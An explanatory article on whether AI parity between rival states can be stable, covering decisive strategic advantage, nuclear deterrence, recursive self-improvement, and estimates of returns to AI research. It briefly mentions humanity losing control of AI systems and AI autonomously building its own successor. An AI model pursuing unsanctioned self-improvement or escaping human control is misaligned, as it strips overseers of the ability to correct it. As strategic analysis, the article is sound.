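# Decisive strategic advantage and whether AI parity between rival states can be stable

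## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and why it bears on security

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers on AI and international security have since used it to ask what would happen if one state, usually the United States or China, built such systems well before the others.

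On a modest view of what a government owes its citizens, it must protect them from foreign attack and coercion, which it can do without being the strongest state in the world. Two rivals with roughly equal AI might both manage this, much as the United States and the Soviet Union lived for decades with comparable nuclear arsenals. But if a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive advantage, parity would give little lasting protection, and even a government with no wish to dominate others might conclude that it has to get ahead and stay ahead.

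### Four definitions

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let an actor "achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes him in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. The definition also concerns what the holder can do, which the blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, notes that Bostrom kept separate from what the holder will do. Pimpale objects that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts. An engineered disease that killed 99% of humanity might be an option for a terrorist group, but not for a democracy.

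For some years after 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs and practical means of delivering them. In the comments under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that this may have been a decisive strategic advantage, because the United States could have struck Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would more likely have driven it to overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle this counterfactual, but the American monopoly arguably fell short of what Bostrom's definition requires.

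Later writers have changed the definition. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) write of a "decisive military advantage" over states that lack superintelligence. To provide it, AI would have to produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability and undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. Katzke and Futerman require a rapid leap because advantage is relative. If military capability improved gradually, rivals could keep up by running their own projects, and if they could see early on where a project was heading, they could interfere with it.

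*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two tiers of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" on power would upend the nuclear balance and leave the fate of rivals up to the holder. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adopts a definition of decisive strategic advantage from forthcoming work by Coates, under which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and hold that position indefinitely.

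### Where the definitions differ

A decisive military advantage is the ability to win a war at tolerable cost. Coates's definition also covers every other lever of power, and winning a war does not guarantee control of those. In the chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) called *The free world must prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can matter. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The American-led coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. Mateusz points to the later American war in Iraq, along with Vietnam and Afghanistan, as cases in which a far stronger state failed to get the government it wanted. The same post also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and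 have violently repelled every attempt at contact, although Mateusz concedes that industrialised countries have had little to gain by trying harder.

A strict definition makes a decisive advantage harder to reach, but it does not make anyone safer from lesser advantages. A rival that could shut down another country's power grid and hospitals at will could coerce that country's government without disabling its nuclear weapons or wanting to govern it. The victim might threaten nuclear retaliation, but a threat to answer a blackout with nuclear war is hard to believe. Subnuclear dominance is therefore a serious concern for anyone trying to protect citizens, even if "complete world domination" is out of reach.

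The definitions also differ on how long the dominance must last. Coates requires it to last indefinitely. Katzke and Futerman set no duration, and neither does Bostrom's short formula, although pimpale reads Bostrom as tying the idea to the "singleton", a permanent world government with only one decision-making agency. A temporary advantage could become permanent if its holder used it to stop everyone else, so under pimpale's working definition, an actor has a decisive advantage if it could, and plausibly would, stop all others from developing technology stronger than its own while continuing to develop its own. By that test, a brief lead may be enough if the leader can act on it before rivals recover. Patell and Guest point out that if a state instead expects its rival's advantage to fade, it needs assurance of good treatment only until then.

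Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to dominance of any duration. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When both sides have it, neither gains by attacking first, because the attacker would lose its own cities. According to Pimpale, this capability depends on leaders who remain able and willing to order retaliation, weapons that survive the attack, and damage that the attacker cannot avoid through shelters or missile defence. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would have to remove at least one of these conditions.

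Katzke and Futerman include this requirement in their definition, and Hendrycks and colleagues use it to distinguish their two tiers. Patell and Guest leave it out of their definition but hold that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions. They add that Coates thinks a state is unlikely to meet these conditions just by being the only one with powerful AI. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check even on technologically very powerful states. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects that superintelligence would let its owner destroy a rival's deterrent pre-emptively.

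### Parity, leads and gaps

Two states have parity when their AI capabilities are close enough that neither can use the difference to disarm or subjugate the other, even if their best systems don't match on every task. Parity is *stable* when small leads do not grow into large ones and neither side gains by racing for a decisive lead or by striking first. Parity can be unstable even between states that are equal on a given day, because each fears that the other is a few months from a breakthrough. Governments have sometimes given up advantage for stability. Patell and Guest cite points in the Cold War when the United States deliberately shaped its nuclear forces for strategic stability instead of for winning a nuclear war.

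How far being ahead threatens parity depends on the difference between a lead and a capability gap, which public debate often blurs. A *lead* is the number of months by which one state's AI is ahead of another's. A *capability gap* is the difference in what the two states' systems can do at the same moment. If capability, on some measure, doubles every D months, a state with a lead of L months has systems 2^(L/D) times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead means a ratio of about 1.4. If AI research accelerated until capability doubled every month, the same lead would mean a ratio of 64. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a measure of AI capability that converts into military power. A ratio of 64 on some benchmark could mean anything from a minor problem for the rival to its overwhelming defeat.

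Aschenbrenner's case depends on this kind of acceleration. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991. In a rapid intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes much faster, he thinks only months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

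*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explicitly denies that superintelligence has a discrete threshold that would automatically bring American supremacy if the United States reached it a week before China. It argues that the size of the gap matters, and that China would be unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its AI always remained nearly as good as American AI. This is less opposed to Aschenbrenner's view than it first appears, because IAPS also names an intelligence explosion as something that could trigger a decisive advantage. Both accounts emphasize the size of the gap, but they differ on how quickly a short lead in time could produce a wide gap in capability.

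A *discontinuity* is a point at which a small lead yields power far out of proportion to its size. One could occur in AI development, if AI systems doing AI research sped up their own improvement. One could also occur in warfare. A state's AI might improve smoothly until its sensors could find all of a rival's hidden submarines, so smooth progress in AI is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

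The *security-only standard* is the view that a state owes its citizens enough AI capability to protect them from attack and coercion, but need not be ahead of its rivals. *Supremacy* is a lasting AI lead over all rivals, sought as a goal of policy. The capability needed to meet the security-only standard depends on what rivals can do with theirs, so a state could meet it comfortably one year and fail it the next without losing any capability of its own.

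### The argument from instability to supremacy

The case that a security-minded state must nonetheless seek supremacy runs as follows.

1. Starting from parity, a rival could reach a decisive strategic advantage.
2. The rival would use that advantage to attack or coerce other states.
3. Nothing short of being ahead prevents this.

Therefore a state that must protect its citizens must seek supremacy.

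This argument is for people who accept the security-only standard. Katzke and Futerman observe that advocates of racing appeal to the need to keep adversaries from getting a decisive advantage first, not to expansion or hegemony. Mateusz separates several theses that writers often combine when they argue for an American race, including the thesis that it would be good, other things equal, for the United States to hold a decisive advantage. The security argument does not need that thesis, and it does not depend on anyone's rule being benign. A Chinese official could make the same argument with the United States as the rival, but two states cannot both be ahead, so racing for the lead cannot make both of them safe.

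Whether a rival could reach a decisive advantage from parity (premise 1) is mostly a question about technology and economics. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that yields better AI systems, could turn a short lead into a wide gap. Runaway economic growth could turn that gap into an overwhelming arsenal, and a counterforce strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before it can use them, could remove the last obstacle. On the other hand, laggards have ways to catch up, and nuclear forces may survive a strike. The "could" in the premise has to mean that the risk is large enough to justify the cost and danger of racing. A bare possibility would justify very little, because almost any technology might conceivably give a rival dominance.

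Premise 2, that the rival would use its advantage, concerns the rival's intentions and how far anyone can know them. At least one historical case is encouraging. When only the United States had practical atomic weapons, senior American military figures were among those who favoured preventive war, but according to pimpale, the idea never got past a strategy exercise. This is weak evidence, because it is only one case and the monopoly may not have been decisive. Patell and Guest describe a deeper difficulty, which they call the type shift problem. Leaders and their aims change, and a state that is sincerely restrained today may become aggressive once overwhelming power is within reach. Promises and agreements also bear on this premise, as does the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot believably promise not to exploit its future strength.

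Patell and Guest also list three things an adversary of the United States might be unsure of: whether AI can give a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether it would want to use one to destroy other states. Doubts about possibility and trajectory weaken premise 1, and doubts about intention weaken premise 2. Together, these doubts reduce the danger. If, for illustration, a state gave each a probability of one half, conditional on those before it, it would face a one-in-eight chance of the outcome it fears. That is a serious risk when the outcome is subjugation, but it is far from certainty. Patell and Guest think that under realistic uncertainty a modest amount of reassurance might keep a rival from desperate measures.

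The claim that only a lead prevents this (premise 3) is the easiest to challenge, because it is a claim about every alternative. A state might stay close enough behind that no dangerous gap opens, or it might rely on nuclear retaliation. It might threaten to sabotage any project that bids for dominance, the arrangement that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It might also reach an agreement that both sides can verify. If any of these works well enough, the conclusion fails even if the rival could gain a decisive advantage and would use it. A preventive attack, launched because the rival is expected to be much stronger later, is also an alternative of a sort, though a terrible one.

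The conclusion also does not follow directly from the premises. Even if only a lead would prevent subjugation, seeking one could make citizens less safe, because the attempt might fail or provoke a war. Mateusz treats it as a separate thesis that racing remains the best bet even after allowing for rivals' reactions, and notes that an arms race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms whoever comes out ahead. Katzke and Futerman go furthest, arguing that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a rival has every reason to attack the project before it succeeds. On their view, the belief that makes the race seem necessary also makes it dangerous. They assume without argument that the rival understands the stakes. Their argument also requires that the rival can see the project, which they support by saying that a project of the necessary scale would probably be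 impossible to keep secret.

### Who holds which view

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort expert opinion by what people expect AI to do to the world. Under the "dominance doctrine", the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over all others. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace of progress but expect humanity to lose control of the systems, so that no state wins. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over much human work without enabling any military technology that lets one actor prevail over the rest. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that many experts hedge. Their classification reveals an unstated assumption in the argument for supremacy, that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it.

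Aschenbrenner is the clearest proponent of the winner-take-all view. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, moved in the same direction when its 2024 report recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the report for citing no evidence that the Chinese government meant to develop such AI to gain a decisive advantage. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, and also calls for slowing the pace of development.

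President Trump has described the AI race as winner-take-all. "Whoever wins AI wins", he told reporters in September 2026, according to Anews in *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). Later that month he said at the White House that the race will have only a winner and a loser, and he doubted that anyone could come second, according to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets in *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026). Taken literally, that rules out parity. But he has not explained what the winner wins, so it would be rash to assume he means a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. At the United Nations he predicted that AI could be bigger than the industrial revolution, as Republic World reported in *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*. Katzke and Futerman, however, use the industrial revolution as their example of a transformation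 that spreads gradually through economies and leaves other states likely to keep rough military parity.

Few sceptics deny outright that a decisive advantage is possible. IAPS denies that there is a threshold, Coates doubts that the technical conditions will hold, and Mateusz is unsure whether the United States could gain such an advantage soon enough to justify the effort. In a 2014 discussion under Grace's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to regard AI as exceptional. Much of the present disagreement is still about whether capabilities will change that fast.

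Chinese official views do not fit neatly into this picture, and it is a mistake to infer them from American ones. In early 2025, Mateusz found that the Chinese Communist Party had stated no clear position on whether it would pursue AI that would confer a decisive advantage. AI was one of the party's many major priorities, and most of its interest was in particular applications. Official talk of leading the world in AI and using it to expand the country's economic and military power is evidence of ambition, but not of a plan for world domination or a belief that it is possible.

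Since then, Xi Jinping's public statements have focused on control. He warned of a "loss of control" of the technology in June 2026 and a month later called on countries to keep AI under human control, CBS News reported in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. He repeated the message to Trump in Shenzhen in November, according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted by the Brazilian magazine Veja in *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, and asked for closer coordination between the two countries against security risks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents also agreed at that meeting that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

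Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing has nonetheless rejected calls to slow AI development because it sees them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". When Amodei argued for a large democratic lead, China's Foreign Ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupt the global governance of AI. Chinese analysts also seem to see more state purpose in American AI than Americans do. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

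Leaders' speeches are weak evidence of intentions in any country, and a government quietly seeking a decisive advantage would have good reason to talk about cooperation. The public record is consistent with a Chinese government that does not believe in decisive advantages, one that fears an American advantage, or one that wants its own. The record does support the view that Beijing treats American talk of a lead as a threat, so any decision about whether to seek a decisive advantage has to account for the rival's reaction.

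## Recursive self-improvement and how a small lead could grow

A lead of a few months would produce a widening capability gap if AI progress accelerated, and many writers on AI expect recursive self-improvement to cause that acceleration. The mathematician I. J. Good described an extreme version in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that far surpassed humans at every such activity could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Recent work, including Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), examines when that conclusion holds.

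### The feedback loop

AI systems can already write code, propose experiments and analyse results. This work produces better AI software, which includes the model's design, training methods, training data and supporting tools. Better software gives a laboratory more research labour from the same chips. For example, if it halves the computing that one automated researcher needs, the laboratory can run twice as many, and those researchers begin the next round of improvements.

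Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, ask whether this loop could accelerate progress with a fixed stock of chips. They focus on software because physical manufacturing does not limit how fast it can improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, treat the software loop as one of three. Hardware changes more slowly. Ord says it might take decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique manufacturers use to make the most advanced chips.

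The loop does not necessarily accelerate, because software becomes harder to improve as researchers use up the easier ideas. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If AI systems do all the research, each doubling of efficiency gives the laboratory twice as many researchers. With r = 2, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much work as the last, so the larger workforce finishes it in about 0.7 times the time. With r = 1/2, the next doubling needs four times as much work, so the larger workforce takes twice as long. With r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same.

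The simplest equation for growth of this kind is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is the capability of the AI, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k and p are constants. The exponent p gives three regimes:

- If p is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. At p = 0, capability rises in a straight line.
- If p equals 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time.
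- If p is greater than 1, growth is faster than exponential, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Several recent papers adapt a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. One parameter, λ, measures how much progress rises when more researchers work at the same time, and another, β, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In this model r = λ/β, and once AI supplies all the labour, p = 1 + λ − β, so p is greater than 1 exactly when r is.

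If p is greater than 1, A becomes infinite on a particular date in the equation. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. Some limit would take effect first, but the equation could still describe a period of very fast growth before then, much as an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that two states follow the same path and one is always four months ahead. The table compares three paths that start from a capability of 1, where t is the number of months since the leader was at that level. The figures are the leader's AI capability divided by its rival's.

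| Month | Straight line: 1 + t/4 | Doubling every four months | Faster than exponential: 24/(24 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 23 | 1.17 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

With exponential growth, the leader is always twice as capable as its rival. When returns fall, as on the straight line, the ratio shrinks towards 1, so the same lead in time matters less each month. On the accelerating path, capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks and about 3 weeks. The ratio stays small for most of two years and then rises quickly. At month 23, the leader's capability is 24 and its rival's is 4.8. For the first 20 months, the ratio is lower than under exponential growth, so a small gap early on is poor evidence that the gap will stay small.

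The path 24/(24 − t) solves the growth equation with p = 2. This is a generous assumption, because in Jones's model it would mean that software never becomes harder to improve. An exponent between 1 and 2 gives the same kind of curve, but it takes longer to become steep from the same starting pace.

A large ratio may also last only briefly. If the leader hits some limit at a capability of 24 in month 23, its rival reaches 8 by month 25 and 24 by month 27, so the leader's fivefold advantage disappears in four months. On pimpale's working definition, the advantage would be decisive only if the leader could use those months to stop its rival from progressing.

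These ratios depend on the scale. Ord's example is chess, where Elo ratings are the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A fivefold ratio on one scale could be a modest difference on another, but the lead in months is the same on every scale.

### How fast the loop can turn

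A laboratory has to design, train and test a system before that system can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time* and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so capability cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however much each generation adds. It can do so only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total.

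Ord illustrates this with an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on, and so double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. Ord thinks the doubling time would stop shrinking in a real process. AI researchers can redesign the tools around a model in seconds, but designing a better way to train the model itself takes months, and the fastest improvement cycles affect only a small part of what makes AI better. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up from its human-driven rate to a much faster exponential rate, stay there for a while and then level off.

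A floor of this kind would greatly affect how much the four-month lead matters, because the leader's advantage depends on how many generations fit into those four months. Suppose each generation doubles capability and no generation can take less than three months. The accelerating path then holds only until about month 21, after which both states double every three months and the leader ends up about 2.5 times as capable. With a floor of two weeks, the same lead would amount to more than eight doublings, making the leader about 400 times as capable.

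A sharp but steady speed-up would therefore be enough to endanger parity. Ord gives the example of AI making research ten times faster without changing the shape of the progress curve, so that a decade of progress takes a year. A four-month lead would then equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. If capability had previously doubled every four months, the leader would be about 1,000 times as capable as its rival. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

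### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it. Eth and Davidson collected studies of how much less computing AI systems need over time to reach the same performance. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the computing needed to run a system fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. In the game Dota, it found that training efficiency doubled every 25 days, though over a much shorter period. For language models, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. A less formal analysis found that the cost efficiency of running them doubled every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

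Eth and Davidson settled on about six months for language models. They compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which puts r above 1. If so, they argue, the first systems able to do all AI research could produce much better ones within months, without any new chips. They also cite an analysis of algorithms of all kinds in which close to half of the families examined had barely improved in several decades on problems with very large datasets. The record of language models might therefore be a poor guide if AI moved to a very different kind of software.

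Other estimates are less favourable to an explosion. Ho and Whitfill, in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), estimated returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their ranges included values above and below 1, with much of the probability above it, but they regard the available measures of research input and output as very imperfect. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), count both staff and computing for experiments as research effort. On their figures, software efficiency, staff and experimental computing have each roughly tripled every year, which puts the return at about 1, on the boundary.

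That figure changes a lot with different inputs. Eth and Davidson's doubling time of six months means a fourfold gain a year, which gives a return of about 1.3 if research effort triples over the same year. Anson Ho of Epoch estimated in 2026 that efficiency rises tenfold a year across the whole process, which gives about 2.1. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) put progress in the main training stage at 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest, which gives about 0.4 and 0.8. These estimates cover different periods and parts of the process, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, published estimates can put the return clearly above or below the line. Ord adds that the loop's behaviour is extremely sensitive near that line, and that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited stretch can confirm or rule out an explosion.

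How far an explosion would go is even less certain. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) tries to estimate this, and the answer depends on how much room software has left to improve. In a comment on the paper, a co-author said this part relied on interviews in which people guessed how large the remaining gains might be, and he called the estimates "especially speculative". He accepted that a wider range would be fair, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

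### How much AI helps to build AI in 2026

The return to research describes what would happen if AI did all the work. Until then, the strength of the loop also depends on how much each improvement in AI helps the people who build it. Cunningham and colleagues combine these two factors. They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Multiplying the computing used in training by about 2.7 has historically added about 6.5 points, and they assume that better software has the same effect as more computing. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration if those 6.5 points multiply research effort by at least 2.7, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if adopting the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

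The available evidence suggests less than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Estimates from that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one by Becker and colleagues found that it made them slower. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from a survey of its own staff. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very probably too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

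This calculation is rough, as they acknowledge, and its result depends heavily on the return to research. With Ho's estimate of tenfold gains a year, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would exceed it. But technical workers surveyed in early 2026 by METR, an evaluation organisation, reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4% per point over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each point to be growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over more than a year could therefore understate the current figure.

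They collect other signs that AI's contribution is growing, most of which come from the AI companies themselves:

- Favaro and Clark of Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Favaro and Clark also compared Claude with human researchers at making AI research decisions. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
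- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

Lines of code measure volume, and more code does not necessarily mean faster research. OpenAI's figure is good evidence that the company finds the agents useful, but it has not published the share itself, and a tiny share could still be small after a 100-fold rise. Test results are also mixed. In the companies' own reports, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but do badly at complex debugging. Trehan and Chopra (2026) studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing what to study and carrying it out. No company publishes how much it spends on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much extra capability speeds up research, which would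 be much stronger evidence than surveys.

Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR reported that experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing would triple by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Clark could be right without progress accelerating much, because a system might automate all the research and still run into diminishing returns.

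An accelerating loop might also be hard to recognise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the process much as epidemiologists model the spread of disease. Its reproduction number compares how strongly a gain in AI feeds into further gains with how quickly research gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. A laboratory can pass 1 before any acceleration shows, because growth near the threshold is slow. Extra money, staff or chips can also produce rapid progress while the number stays below 1. A steep rise in benchmark scores is therefore not enough to tell whether the loop has become self-sustaining.

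### The case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad is among the best-known sceptics of an intelligence explosion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) among works arguing that the case for one often rests on poorly supported premises about how fast growth would accelerate or what greater intelligence would achieve in practice.

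History supports the doubt about growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort, so progress slows when the number of human researchers is fixed. The usual reply is that AI would increase the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI could do all AI research, a company could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today, and that each software improvement would increase that number. This reply depends on returns exceeding 1, so it is only as strong as the estimates above.

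Another objection is that automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on a limited number of chips. Whether this stops the loop depends on whether extra labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from how much labour and computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so how far the companies switched towards it shows how easily labour and computing can replace each other.

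The elasticity of substitution measures how easily research labour and computing can replace each other. Above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce computing, and a software explosion is possible if the returns are high enough. Below 1, the shortage of computing eventually limits progress. An explosion would then require software to become easier to improve as it advances, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible because it would let even a fixed human workforce cause one. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggested that labour and computing substitute easily for each other. Their other model, which accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing as models get larger, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra frontier experiments.

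They had only 27 yearly observations from four companies, and the data on research computing were especially weak. Based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that OpenAI devoted about 90% of its R&D computing that year to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong value would not affect the estimated elasticity, but changes in the ratio over time could, so neither result settles the dispute.

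Researchers who expect an explosion reply that a laboratory with plenty of careful labour can save computing by designing better experiments and testing more ideas at small scale. Eth and Davidson add that algorithmic progress has reduced the computing that experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them each year. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this reply, because algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which better algorithms help only up to the scale of computing available. A laboratory that stopped adding chips would then stagnate however good its algorithms became. If computing is the bottleneck, the state with more chips has the advantage, and a few months' lead in software matters less.

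Training time is a separate obstacle, since a new generation of AI can take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect the loop to shorten this too, because more efficient training takes less time. That may work for a while, but Ord's floor on generation times would limit how far it can go. Burtsev's model has a similar limit. Once research is very fast, a gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, and only shorter cycles can speed up growth further.

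AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose a laboratory spends half its computing on one process that AI can improve and half on another that it cannot. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for the first process, the total would only halve, and progress would then stall until AI could help with the other half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train one of the company's language models by 1%. It would take about 70 successive gains of that size to halve the training time.

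A shortage of good data could also limit self-improvement, though AI systems might help produce more. Opposition from local residents could slow the growth of computing power. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The doubt about what intelligence would achieve in practice also has some support. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think an explosion in these narrow skills is more likely in the near term than one across all skills, and the narrow skills are enough to keep the loop going. They allow that progress could spill over, for instance if a narrow system discovered a much more efficient way to learn. A narrow explosion would be less alarming to a rival state than a general one, since planning a war is much harder for a computer to check,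 but it would still be worrying because computers can check whether a program breaks into other software.

### Whether the leader would pull away

The four-month example assumes that neither state's progress affects the other's. But Burtsev notes that laboratories observe one another, recruit from the same pool of people and reuse software, so an advance in one can speed up research in another. In his model, several laboratories can accelerate together even when none of them could do so alone.

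Suppose two laboratories are identical. Let a be the further progress that a gain in one laboratory produces there, and b the progress it produces in the other, both measured on the scale of Burtsev's reproduction number. In his equations, gains common to both laboratories grow if a + b is greater than 1, but a gap between them grows only if a − b is greater than 1. Progress accelerates for both if a = 0.7 and b = 0.4, and also if a = 1.3 and b = 0.1, but any gap shrinks in the first case and widens in the second. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that an intelligence explosion need not end parity if enough of each side's progress reaches the other.

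Secrecy and export controls reduce b. They make the gap more likely to widen, but they may also slow the leader down, because it loses what it would have learned from its rival. In the first case, cutting b to zero would end the acceleration.

A company with better AI earns more, and can spend the extra money on chips and data that improve its AI further. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop already operates inside AI companies, and they warn that even small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in capability. Amodei, quoted by Whitfill and Wu, similarly wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to make smarter AI. That is possible if the leader's loop is strong and its rival learns little from the leader. If returns fall, the same lead becomes less valuable each year, even if the leader keeps it.

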